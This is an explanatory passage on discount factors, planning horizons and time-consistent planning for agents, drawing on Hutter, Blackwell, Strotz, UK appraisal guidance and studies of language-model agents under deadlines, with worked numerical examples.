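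Comparing discount factors directly can also be misleading. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles 1/(1 − γ) from 2 steps to 4, and raising γ from 0.996 to 0.998 also doubles it, from 250 steps to 500. Looking further ahead usually takes more computation too. Value iteration, a standard method, starts with a guess at the value of every state and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so cutting that error to a thousandth takes 135 rounds when γ is 0.95 and 688 when γ is 0.99.

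Besides geometric discounting, an agent can use a finite horizon, which gives rewards a weight of 1 up to the last period and 0 afterwards. Hutter also considers quadratic discounting, in which a reward in period k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The next table compares these weightings using his half-weight horizon. In the last column, the agent must start the three-payment project at once or lose it.

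| Weights | Half-weight horizon in period k | In period 1 | In period 81 | When the agent accepts the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, ending with period 100 | (101 − k)/2 | 50 | 10 | Periods 1 to 98 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 13.5 | 13.5 | Always |
| Quadratic | k | 1 | 81 | Period 11 onwards |

As time passes, the agent with a finite horizon becomes more short-sighted, the geometric agent stays the same, and the quadratic agent becomes more far-sighted. In period 1, the quadratic agent gives next period's reward a third as much weight as this period's, so three periods is too long to wait. By period 11, that ratio has risen to 11/13, or about 0.85, and the project is just worthwhile.

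Hutter finds this kind of discounting attractive because nobody has to choose a timescale in advance. He also suggests that it resembles how people plan, since at age k they seldom look more than about k years ahead. A designer may still not want an agent that turns down good three-period projects for its first ten periods. All three schemes attach weights to calendar periods, so the agent doesn't change its mind about a plan merely because time has passed.

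### When a larger γ reverses the choice

In the three-payment project, a larger γ always makes starting more attractive. In the environment with rewards of 2, 10 and 11, a larger γ similarly favours actions whose rewards are larger but start later. The first action is best when γ is below about 0.585, the second when γ is between about 0.585 and 0.909, and the third when γ is above about 0.909.

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the agent's choice changes and then changes back as the discount factor γ rises. An agent at a fork can go left and receive 10 at once. If it goes right, it receives nothing at first, 50 after one step and −50 after two. Going right is therefore worth 50γ − 50γ².

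| γ | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |

The agent's choice switches at γ values of about 0.276 and 0.724. With a small γ, the agent gives little weight to either the gain of 50 or the loss that follows, so it goes left. In the middle range, it gives the gain enough weight to go right but discounts the loss much more heavily. With a large γ, the gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the agent goes left again. Making an agent somewhat more far-sighted can therefore lead it into a trap that a very short-sighted agent would avoid.

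There is no general limit to such reversals. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that even with only two policies, the better one can switch any even number of times as γ rises, at any chosen values of γ. Their construction generalises the fork. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the other leads through a long series of gains and losses. The value of the series is a polynomial in γ, and one can choose the gains and losses so that it crosses 1 at those values.

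In any particular decision process with finitely many states and actions, however, the best policy has to stop changing before γ reaches 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a process always has a policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1, now called a Blackwell optimal policy. The proof relies on the value of a fixed policy being a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either always zero or zero at only finitely many points. Since only finitely many policies map states to actions, their ranking is fixed above some γ less than 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that this also divides the whole range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy.

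At the fork, going left is Blackwell optimal. In the three-payment project, the Blackwell optimal policy is to start at once and finish. Like every Blackwell optimal policy, it also has the highest possible average reward. However, a policy can have the highest average reward without being Blackwell optimal. An agent that never starts the project also averages 4 a period, but it has a lower discounted return for every γ above 0.848.

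Blackwell optimality is useful when a task has no natural discount factor, but it can be hard to tell how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a sufficiently high γ using only the number of states and the sizes of the numbers in the problem. For the three-payment project, which has four states, their formula requires a γ within about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ of 1, although anything above 0.848 would do. The formula must hold for the worst-case process of a given size, so it gives a much higher γ than an ordinary process needs.

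*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies discounting to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Among policies that are right equally often, any γ below 1 favours reaching the correct answer sooner. But if γ is too small, training may favour a policy that is faster but less often right. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 100 steps and another is right 80% of the time after 50. The slower policy has the higher discounted value only if 0.9γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 0.8γ⁵⁰, which requires a γ above about 0.9976. Training with a γ of 0.99 would therefore favour the faster policy, even though it gives ten fewer correct answers in every hundred.

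## Choosing a horizon and giving it to the agent

A task often doesn't determine which discount factor or horizon is right, and unlimited computing power would not settle the choice. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could carry out the full calculation. The definition leaves a designer almost nothing to adjust except the horizon, and Hutter calls that choice the model's "only significant arbitrariness".

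### Hutter's candidates

If the designer knows that the agent will run for exactly m steps, the correct horizon is m. But the agent's lifetime is usually unknown, because people run an agent for longer if its work is good. The designer can avoid naming a last step by discounting rewards by the agent's chance of surviving each step. This introduces an arbitrary timescale unless somebody can measure that chance, which is hard when the owner may switch the agent off at any time.

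Another candidate is a fixed horizon so large that it should never matter. Hutter suggests 2^65536, which has nearly 20,000 digits but a very short description. He is unsure whether the exact choice then hardly matters or is a central problem for planning. One of his examples shows how the choice could matter. An agent that works for n days in a row can take n² days of holiday. It gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work.

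| Lifetime in days | Best plan | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Work 10 days, then rest for 100 | 100 |
| 10,100 | Work 100 days, then rest for 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^65536 | Work about 2^32768 days, then rest | Almost 2^65536 |
| Infinite | Keep working | 0 |

If an agent plans for 2^65536 days and its owner switches it off after a billion, it will have worked the whole time and gained nothing. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would have given it about 667 million days of rest.

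Hutter also defines an infinite horizon that avoids infinite totals. The agent takes an action that is best for infinitely many finite horizons. Such an action exists whenever the agent has finitely many actions to choose from. In the holiday example, that action is always to work one more day, so the agent never rests.

If the horizon grows with the agent's age, as under quadratic discounting, the designer doesn't have to preset a timescale. An agent that looks about as far ahead as it has already lived soon earns a holiday long enough to fill its horizon, and takes it. Hutter thinks such a horizon might meet every practical need, but he is uncomfortable with building a limit on far-sightedness into a general theory. The designer must also keep the horizon close to the agent's age, because a multiple such as 1,000 would be another number to justify.

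One proposal is to give the reward in period k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. The resulting effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. But a round number such as a million has a shorter program than most numbers near it, so period 1,000,000 would count for more than most of its neighbours. No program can calculate K for every number, so this weighting is better suited to theory than to a working agent.

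### Conventions in official guidance

Officials who appraise treatments and public projects also have to choose a horizon, and they usually do so by convention. They count the same years for every option so that the options are comparable, and they stop at some year so that the total can be calculated. They can do this without believing that later consequences are worthless. For example, an official who ends a road appraisal at year 60 may expect people to keep driving on the road after that.

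NICE, which recommends treatments for public funding in England, describes how it chooses a horizon in a 2026 manual, *NICE technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies guidance*. It requires a standard set of methods, called the "reference case", so that its decisions are consistent across diseases. The horizon must be long enough to capture all important differences in costs or outcomes between the treatments. It must be a lifetime if the treatments differ in how long patients survive, or if the benefits last for the rest of a patient's life. A shorter horizon can be acceptable if the treatments don't differ in their effect on mortality and the other differences end fairly soon.

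Suppose a treatment costs £20,000 at the start and gives a patient an extra 0.1 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in each of the next ten years. One QALY is equivalent to a year in full health. Without discounting, the treatment costs £20,000 per QALY over ten years but £40,000 per QALY over five. NICE asks companies to present results that value a QALY at £25,000 and at £35,000. The treatment is good value at both figures over a ten-year horizon, but at neither over a five-year one.

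Clinical trials rarely follow patients for a lifetime, so estimates for the later years are often extrapolated. NICE considers it desirable to compare several scenarios for those years, including one in which the treatment brings no further benefit once patients stop taking it. If the patients in the example stop after five years, that scenario also gives £40,000 per QALY. Anyone who departs from the reference case must justify doing so and estimate how much it changes the result.

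For public projects, the UK government's *Green Book* (2026) contains a list of standard horizons:

- 60 years for infrastructure, such as roads, railways and new buildings
- 30 years for refurbishing existing buildings
- 10 years for regulations and most other proposals

The stated aim is to cover a proposal's whole lifetime, including any decommissioning, and so avoid short-termism. If significant effects last beyond 60 years, as they may with vaccination or nuclear waste, officials must agree a different period with HM Treasury, the finance ministry. If an asset still has value at the end of the period, they add this residual value to the sum. This is the same as setting V₀ to a nonzero value in backward induction.

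The UK government also requires sensitivity analysis, which tests how the result changes with the main assumptions. At a minimum, officials must test the preferred option and calculate its switching values, the values that assumptions would have to reach for the option to stop being worthwhile. In the three-payment project, the switching value of the prize is 42. The horizon also has a switching value, which is three periods, so a designer who is sure that at least three periods matter needn't settle the exact number.

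### Whether a cut-off is a value judgement

The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that it was ethically indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight merely because they are later. A cut-off seems even harder to defend, since a 10-year horizon counts an injury in year 10 in full but ignores the same injury in year 11. Writing about machine ethics in 2009, Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton argued that consequentialism, which judges acts by their consequences, has many "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. The evaluation horizon fits that description, so if they are right, a designer who picks one is making an ethical choice as well as a technical one.

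One reply is that giving later effects less weight need not mean indifference to people who live later. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which supplements the Green Book, breaks the standard annual discount rate of 3.5% into parts.

| Reason for discounting | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| Pure time preference, or impatience | 0.5% |
| Catastrophes and other systemic risks | 1.0% |
| People in the future will probably be richer, so extra money will benefit them less | 2.0% |

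Ramsey's objection applies directly only to the first 0.5%. The other parts depend on estimates of what the future will be like, though judging how much less a richer person benefits from extra money is also partly an ethical question.

A cut-off can't be divided up like this. The Green Book's discount rate falls to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75. At these rates, about 18% of the present value of a constant, perpetual benefit comes after year 60. Ending the sum at year 60 omits that share unless a residual value replaces it.

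For horizons of more than 50 years, the February 2026 guidance requires officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. HM Treasury takes this rule from the Stern Review of climate economics, which argued that pure time preference was ethically indefensible when a decision would irreversibly transfer substantial wealth from the future to the present. A benefit of £100 million in year 60 is worth £14.7 million today at the standard rates and £19.2 million without pure time preference. Officials must explain the difference between the two results.

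According to HM Treasury, critics had told an earlier government review that the standard rate unfairly counted against long-term schemes. The Treasury then commissioned an independent review from Freeman and Groom. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), they recommended cutting the rate to 3% and dropping the second calculation. They argue that a present value should be a single number that reflects the government's best judgement of social welfare. For projects that affect several generations, they also recommend a year-by-year account of undiscounted benefits and costs, so that people can discuss fairness separately. They acknowledge that some experts put pure time preference at zero and that there is little good evidence about it.

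Their proposal would also work with a cut-off. An official could rank projects by their value over 60 years and list the main effects expected after that. The cut-off would keep the ranking consistent, and decision-makers could still give weight to the later effects.

This defence works less well for an artificial agent that acts directly on the total. The official's calculation is one input to a decision that people make, and they may notice the nuclear waste in year 61. An agent that maximises a 60-year total has no reason to avoid leaving waste for year 61, even if its designer cares about that year. The designer can add an estimate of the value after year 60 to the total, or require a person to approve actions with lasting effects. Some designers may want a short horizon anyway, because it could make an agent safer.

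Refusing to choose a horizon also involves a value judgement. An agent with an infinite horizon and no discounting must give up any amount now for a large enough gain later, and in the holiday example it never collects the gain.

### When a longer horizon cannot change the first decision

The dispute over the horizon matters only if the horizon affects what the agent does. Planning-horizon theorems give conditions under which looking further ahead cannot change the first decision. A horizon chosen by convention does no harm to that decision if it meets those conditions, even when people disagree about the value of the distant future.

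Hutter proves that in an environment made up of independent episodes of at most l steps each, every horizon of at least l steps leads to the same action. In a series of chess games that each last at most 100 moves, for example, an agent that looks 100 moves ahead plays exactly like one that looks 10,000 moves ahead. Later games add to the total reward, but the agent's moves in the current game don't affect them. If the opponent learns from each game, the games are no longer independent and the result doesn't apply.

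Another of his examples shows a horizon that is too short. An agent can use either of two settings on a machine, and each setting has a fixed cost per use, equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries setting A and finds that it costs 2. Setting B would cost 2.5 on average, so an agent that looks one use ahead will stay with A forever. But an agent that tries B once can then keep the cheaper setting, which will cost 1.75 per use on average.

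| Uses left | Total cost of staying with A | Expected cost of trying B, then using the cheaper setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.25 |

The agent should try B if the horizon is four uses or more, and each additional use increases the advantage of trying it. Horizons of four and four thousand uses therefore lead to the same first decision.

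With discounting, a simple bound shows when the agent has looked far enough. If every reward after the first h periods lies between 0 and R, those rewards can change the comparison between two options by at most

γʰR / (1 − γ)

If the better option's lead after h periods is larger than the most that later rewards can shift the comparison, those rewards cannot reverse the choice. In the three-payment project with a γ of 0.9, starting is ahead by 2.56 after the third period. Suppose the agent knows that its choice won't affect its rewards in periods 4 to 27, and that every later reward will be between 0 and 4. Rewards after period 27 can then shift the comparison by at most 2.33, which is less than 2.56, so the agent should start.

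A bound like this depends on knowing how large later consequences could be. Suppose that finishing the project creates a clean-up bill of 12 in period 10. Without discounting, the project is ahead by 8 over any horizon from three to nine periods, so the result looks settled, but over ten or more periods it is behind by 4. Trying a few longer horizons is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't replace asking what later consequences the project might have.

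### Ways to supply a horizon

Once designers have chosen a horizon, they can give it to an agent in several ways.

| Method | What the designer provides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| End date in the objective | A total that stops counting at a certain time | The agent needs to know the time |
| Discount factor | A value of γ | No clear end, and a large enough distant reward still matters |
| Episode length in training | Practice runs that stop after T steps | The agent may later face longer tasks |
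| Stated deadline | An instruction such as "you have two hours" | The agent must understand the deadline and keep track of time |

An end date or a discount factor sets an agent's horizon directly, as part of the objective. Episode length in training affects the horizon indirectly, because an action gets credit only for rewards that arrive before the episode ends. If every training episode of the three-payment project ended after two periods, the agent would make payments but never receive the prize, so it would learn not to start. It might still not start the project when deployed with ten periods, even though its designer never intended a two-period horizon.

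A stated deadline usually limits when the agent may work, not which consequences count. A manager who tells a programming agent to finish by Friday still cares whether the program crashes on Monday. An agent that took Friday as the end of its evaluation period could choose a quick repair that fails on Saturday. The instruction should therefore state both when the work must end and how long the result must last.

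### Why the agent must see the time remaining

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Pardo and colleagues, deals with agents that learn in runs of limited length. An agent that aims to do well within the limit needs to know how much time is left to assign credit to its actions correctly. If it can't see the time, it has to treat a state the same way however much time is left.

Suppose a run lasts five periods and a new three-payment project becomes available whenever the previous one ends. The agent can see how many payments it has made on the current project but not the current period.

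| Rule when no project is under way | Total over five periods |
|---|---|
| Always start one | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Never start one | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Start one only if at least three periods remain | 20 + 8 = 28 |

Only an agent that knows the time can follow the last rule. During training, an agent without a clock finds that starting a project sometimes gains 20 and sometimes loses 20. The result depends entirely on the period, but it looks random to the agent. Adding the remaining time to the state fixes this, as it does in backward induction.

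Pardo and colleagues note that the omission does less harm when the agent is unlikely to meet the same state at different times, or when γ is so small that the end of the run has little effect on most decisions. In a single project that the agent starts at once, for instance, it can already tell the period from the number of payments. Memory of earlier observations can also help, since an agent that remembers the whole run can count its steps.

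Sometimes the time limit exists only for the trainer's convenience. A trainer may restart a walking robot every thousand steps so that it practises in varied situations, although its real job is to keep walking. Showing the robot the remaining time would teach it to prepare for an end that its real job doesn't have. The paper's remedy is partial-episode bootstrapping, in which the trainer adds an estimate of the value-to-go at the point where the run stopped. If the trainer stops the three-payment project after two payments, the observed total is −20. Adding the 40 that the last period would bring gives the correct total of 20.

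This works only if the estimate is reliable. If an agent's practice runs all start with no payments made and stop after two periods, it never sees the prize and can't estimate the 40. The trainer would have to let some runs continue longer or start some partway through.

### Whether language-model agents act on a stated deadline

A language model that learns of a deadline only at the start has a similar problem. It can look back at the whole conversation, but the text may not show how many seconds have passed. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of models negotiated under a time limit. The researchers told every model the total time at the start, and in one version they also gave the remaining time at every turn. The models that received these updates did better, which suggests that they had trouble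 keeping track of time by themselves.

A clock is not always enough, though. *AgentTime* (2026) discusses TicToc, an earlier test of whether agents consider the age of their information when deciding whether to look it up again. The agents kept making mistakes even when their messages had timestamps. An agent may know that a share price is three hours old and still not realize that it should check again.

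Training can help an agent adapt to a shorter time limit. *Timely Machine* (2026) cut the time allowed for several tasks to 75% of the usual amount. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, didn't adapt and failed to finish its reasoning in time. TimelyLM-8B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning to check the remaining time with a tool and adjust its reasoning, finished more tasks. Among larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 made good use of the timing tool, while GPT-5.1 tended to answer after a single round of reasoning.

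A more recent result suggests that at least one strong model can plan around a deadline without special help. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long engineering tasks, changed the time limit it stated to Claude Opus 5.5 while keeping the task and tools the same. The model read its deadline early in the run and paced its work to fit. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the stated limit affected its behaviour. It doesn't show that other models would do the same, or that pacing leads to the best result. On a task to design an aircraft, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

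How a designer rewards the use of time also matters. According to *AgentTime*, *Timely Machine* rewards models for using the whole time budget. This makes sense if more thinking keeps improving the answer, but it would reward delay in an agent that already has enough information, as in the medical interviews.

These experiments all concern deadlines for doing the work. They don't show whether a model will follow an instruction to ignore consequences after an evaluation period ends. A tester could find out by offering a model the three-payment project and varying only how many periods count. A model that applies the stated horizon should take the side job when two periods count and start the project when three do. The tester should also state that work may continue after the last counted period, so that the model doesn't reject the project merely because it expects to run out of time.

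## Fixed end dates, moving windows and changes of mind

A designer who tells an agent to count outcomes over twelve periods could mean a fixed end date or a moving window. With a fixed end date, the agent counts outcomes only up to period 12, so in period 10 it counts periods 10 to 12. With a moving window, it always counts the current period and the next eleven, so in period 10 it counts periods 10 to 21. The two agents make the same plan in period 1 but may act differently later.

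### Neglect near a fixed end date

Suppose an agent runs a machine and can pay 6 in any period to service it. Each time the agent skips a service, the machine earns 2 less in every later period. If the end date is period 12, a service in period t has a net value of 2 × (12 − t) − 6.

| Period | Later periods that count | Value of a service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 |
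| 10 | 2 | −2 |
| 11 | 1 | −4 |
| 12 | 0 | −6 |

The agent skips the last three services. This saves 18 and costs 6 in lost earnings before the end date, so the agent gains 12. But from period 13 onwards the machine earns 6 less per period. If the owner keeps it for another 20 periods, the skipped services cost the owner 120 in lost earnings.

The agent planned to skip those services when it worked backwards in period 1, so skipping them is not a change of mind. A residual value can correct the plan. If each missed service lowers the machine's estimated value at the end date by more than 6, the agent services the machine even in period 12.

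With a moving window of twelve periods, a service is worth 16 in every period, so the agent never skips one. But it keeps changing its mind. In period 1, like the agent with the fixed end date, it plans to skip the services in periods 10 to 12 because they fall at the end of its window. By period 10, the window extends to period 21, so the agent pays for the service after all. The owner benefits from these changes of plan. A short window would be worse than the fixed end date, however. With a window of three periods, a service is always worth 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, so the agent never services the machine.

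### A reward that the agent never claims

In other tasks, a moving window leads to very bad results. In Hutter's example, the agent can claim a reward only once, and the reward is (k − 1)/k if claimed in period k. Suppose the agent faces this choice from period 2 and has a window of two periods.

| Period | Claim now | Claim next period | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Wait |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Wait |
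| 4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | Wait |
| 100 | 0.9900 | 0.9901 | Wait |

In every period, the agent plans to claim the reward in the next one, so it ends up with nothing. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this task as an example of the worst result inconsistent planning can produce. A longer window doesn't help, because its last period always offers the most. An agent that counts only the current period does better, since it sees no gain from waiting and takes a reward of 1/2 in period 2.

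If a very distant end date replaces the window, the agent claims the reward in its last period. However, every agent with an end date after period 50 waits in period 50. The same is true of any other period, so as the end date recedes, the agents' behaviour approaches a policy of waiting in every period. That policy earns 0, even though the agents' rewards approach 1. An agent following this policy fails without changing its mind, because it never plans to claim the reward in any period.

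### Strotz's result on delay

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people who are free to revise a plan will keep to it if everything turns out as they expected. He separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. Someone looking forward to champagne on 26 September may care about it more because the day is getting closer or because it is their birthday. The birthday matters equally however far away it is, so only the first reason can lead them to change a plan.

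Suppose the weight of a reward depends only on its delay, and let w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights for delays of 0, 1, 2 and more periods. An agent that compares a reward in period 2 with one in period 3 uses the ratio w₂/w₁ if it makes the comparison in period 1, and w₁/w₀ if it makes it in period 2. Unless the two ratios are equal, some pair of rewards will lead it to change its mind. The same argument for later periods gives

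w₁/w₀ = w₂/w₁ = w₃/w₂ = …

Each weight must therefore be the same fraction γ of the one before, which is geometric discounting. No other scheme that depends only on delay keeps plans consistent in every situation.

A window of two periods has weights 1, 1, 0, so the first ratio is 1 and the second is 0. In period 2, the agent gives no weight to period 4, so claiming the reward in period 3 looks best. In period 3, it gives period 4 full weight, so it prefers to wait.

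People's preferences often change as a choice gets closer. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A weight of 1/(1 + delay in days) produces this reversal. A month ahead, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.2 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.4, but on the day of the choice they are worth 100 and 55. With geometric discounting, the $110 is better whenever the daily discount factor γ is above 100/110, or about 0.91, whether the choice is a month away or immediate.

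Strotz thought that an agent with other weights should take its conflict with itself into account, but he did not consider it irrational merely for having that conflict. The agent can bind itself, as Ulysses does, or choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. In the task with the growing reward, an agent that binds itself in period 2 to claim the reward in period 3 gets 2/3.

Lattimore and Hutter analyse the second response as a game between the agent's present and future selves. Suppose the agent with a window of two correctly predicts what it will do next period. If it will claim then, it should wait now. If it will wait then, any later claim is outside its window, so it should claim now. Its policy must therefore be to claim in alternate periods. If it claims in even periods, it gets 1/2 in period 2, and if it claims in odd periods, it gets 2/3 in period 3. Either is much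 better than nothing, but foresight alone doesn't determine which policy the agent will follow. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to choose consistent weights in the first place.

### Weights tied to the calendar

Lattimore and Hutter extend Strotz's result to an agent whose weights can also change with its age. Let w(k, t) be the weight that the agent in period k gives to a reward in period t. They prove that its plans are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

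w(k, t) = αₖ × w(1, t) for every t from k onwards

The condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which option is best. To see why it is necessary, suppose that an agent can take 10 in period 5 or 15 in period 6. When it plans in period 1, it weights period 6 half as much as period 5, so the 15 counts as 7.5 and the agent plans to take the 10. When period 5 arrives, the ratio is 0.8 instead of half, so the 15 counts as 12 and the agent waits.

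The next table applies the condition to the weights on periods 2, 3 and 4.

| Scheme | Seen from period 1 | Seen from period 2 | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date of period 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Window of three periods | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| Geometric, γ = 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | Yes, all weights double |
| 1/(1 + delay) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | No |
| Quadratic, 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 | 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 | Yes |

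A designer can therefore make a consistent agent by choosing one list of weights for calendar periods and never changing it. With quadratic weights, the agent also becomes more far-sighted as it ages. If it is offered Hutter's growing reward at the start of its life, it claims 1/2 in period 2. If the same offer begins in period 101, it waits until the eighth period of the offer and gets 7/8. This is not a change of mind, because the agent has given periods 101 onwards the same weights since the start of its life.

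Raising γ as the agent ages does not have the same effect. Suppose an agent uses a γ of 0.6 in period 1 and 0.9 in period 3, and can have 10 in period 3 or 15 in period 4. In period 1 it plans to take the 10, because 0.6 × 15 is 9. In period 3 it waits for the 15, because 0.9 × 15 is 13.5. Hutter therefore rules out adjusting γ over time as a consistent way to lengthen the horizon.

Theorists still work with calendar weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to other consistent sequences of weights, provided they shrink faster than a geometric sequence. This condition excludes quadratic weights, which shrink more slowly, and therefore the agents that keep growing more far-sighted.

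Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish time consistency from time invariance and stationarity. Time invariance means that the agent ranks future streams of rewards the same way at every date, with time measured from that date. Stationarity means that, at any one date, delaying two options equally doesn't change which is better. Any two of these three properties imply the third. Geometric discounting has all three, a moving window has only time invariance, and a fixed end date keeps time consistency but gives up the other two.

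The distinction matters when an agent acts for several people. Suppose two owners discount geometrically, one with a γ of 0.5 and the other with 0.9, and the agent averages their valuations. In period 1, it compares a reward of 10 in period 2 with a reward of 14 in period 3. The averages are 7 and 7.42, so it plans to wait. In period 2, the averages are 10 and 9.8, so it takes the 10, although neither owner has changed their mind. Millner and Heal prove that the agent can avoid such reversals only by multiplying each owner's influence by that owner's γ every period. The patient owner's share of the influence then rises from 50% to 64% after one period and 99.7% after ten, so the agent stays consistent but the impatient owner soon has almost no say.

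### Estimating what lies beyond the window

Designers often use a short window because looking further ahead takes too much computation. They usually compensate by adding an estimate of the value of the state where the look-ahead stops, as chess programs do. Engineers do the same in receding-horizon control, where the controller plans over a window, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. There, the estimate takes the form of a penalty for ending the window in a bad state.

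Suppose an agent with a two-period window must start the three-payment project at once or lose it. As with a resale price, it starts only if it estimates that being two payments into the project is worth at least 28 more than not having begun. The true difference is 36, because the last period brings 40 on the project and 4 from the side job. The agent still starts if its estimate of this difference is up to 8 too low.

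An estimate that is too high can itself cause a change of mind. Suppose the prize is really 25 but the agent still values the two-payment state at 40. It makes the first payment. One period later, the prize is inside the window, and the agent sees that stopping is better. An agent that keeps meeting such projects would start and abandon one after another.

If the agent's estimates of value at the end of its look-ahead were exactly right, looking one step ahead would be enough, by the Bellman equation. If each estimate may be wrong by up to ε, the errors can shift a comparison by at most 2γʰε, where γ is the discount factor and h is the number of periods the agent looks ahead. With a γ of 0.9, that is 0.70ε for ten periods and 0.01ε for fifty. Looking further ahead therefore reduces the harm a poor estimate can do, but this is guaranteed only with discounting.

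With a long enough window, the agent can sometimes do without estimates. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from inconsistent weights is no greater than the sum of the changes in those weights over time, plus a remainder that becomes negligible in this case. If the designer cuts off geometric weights h periods ahead and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most γʰ of the largest possible total. With a γ of 0.9, that is at most 35% for a window of ten periods and 0.5% for fifty. In an undiscounted window, each new period enters at full weight, so the changes add up without limit and the theorem does not limit the loss.

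Adding an estimate does not stop the agent from putting off Hutter's reward, because claiming it next period is still better than claiming it now. The agent needs a reason not to delay, such as discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, even an agent with a two-period window claims the reward in period 5, as it would with no window.

Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for games such as chess commonly search to a fixed depth but seldom show serious inconsistency, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

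### Hammond's truncated trees

In Hammond's account of truncated decision trees, the number at each cut estimates the expected utility that the agent would have found by analysing the missing branch in full. The agent then works backwards through the tree as usual. For example, a branch with equal chances of reaching an outcome worth 10 or a cut valued at 4 is worth 7, so the agent should prefer it to a certain 6.

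Hammond shows that his earlier case for expected utility, including the 1988 argument from consequences, also applies to these trees. He treats the numbers at the cuts as additional consequences and applies the same conditions to the enlarged set. An agent that meets the conditions must maximise the expected value of a single utility function that covers both final outcomes and cuts. So even an agent with too little time to analyse the full problem should follow the rules of expected utility within the tree it does analyse.

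The result does not show that the numbers are good. Hammond accepts that full rationality would also require justifying them, as it would the agent's probabilities and utilities. One way to improve them is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays many partly random games from a position and averages the results. The conditions also apply to only one tree at a time, so an agent could meet them in every two-period tree it draws and still put off claiming Hutter's reward for ever.

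Hammond expects the agent to redraw its decision tree between decisions. After each choice, it removes the branches it can no longer reach, uses the freed capacity to add detail to the rest, and chooses again. The new tree may contain possibilities the agent had never considered. In his version of the Ulysses story, earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a direct route and a detour. The sorceress Circe adds the sirens' deadly song to the tree, then the option of blocking the crew's ears with wax, and finally the option of tying Ulysses to the mast. An agent cannot list such additions in advance, but if it expects some, it can allow for them in its estimates, for instance by lowering the value of a choice it cannot undo.

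### A moved window or new information

An agent may drop a plan because it has learned something or because its evaluation window has moved. Dropping a plan in response to new information need not be inconsistent. If the agent's policy in period 1 was to finish the project unless the prize fell below 28, it follows that policy by stopping when the prize falls to 25. Strotz asked about the other case, in which events go as expected and the agent still abandons its plan.

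A designer can separate the two causes by recalculating the choice first with the old end date and the new information, then with the new end date and the old information. For example, the maintenance agent with a twelve-period window planned in period 1 to skip the service in period 10. The table shows what that service is worth when period 10 arrives, with and without an inspection showing that a missed service costs 4 a period instead of 2.

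| | End date still period 12 | Window now ends in period 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2 per period, as expected | −2: skip | 16: service |
| Inspection finds a loss of 4 | 2: service | 38: service |

If the agent has learned nothing new, it pays for the service only because the window has moved. But finding the higher loss during the inspection would be enough to justify the same decision. An observer who sees only that the agent paid for the service cannot tell these cases apart, so the designer needs a record of the agent's forecasts and the end date it used.

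A possibility missing from the agent's tree is harder to classify, because the old policy contained no instruction for it. Failing to look for such possibilities can lead to serious mistakes. Hammond describes a 2006 game in which the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, playing the program Deep Fritz, overlooked a checkmate in one move. Kramnik had worked out his line of play five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. In Hammond's reading, he had fixed on a flawed model of the game and did not revise it.

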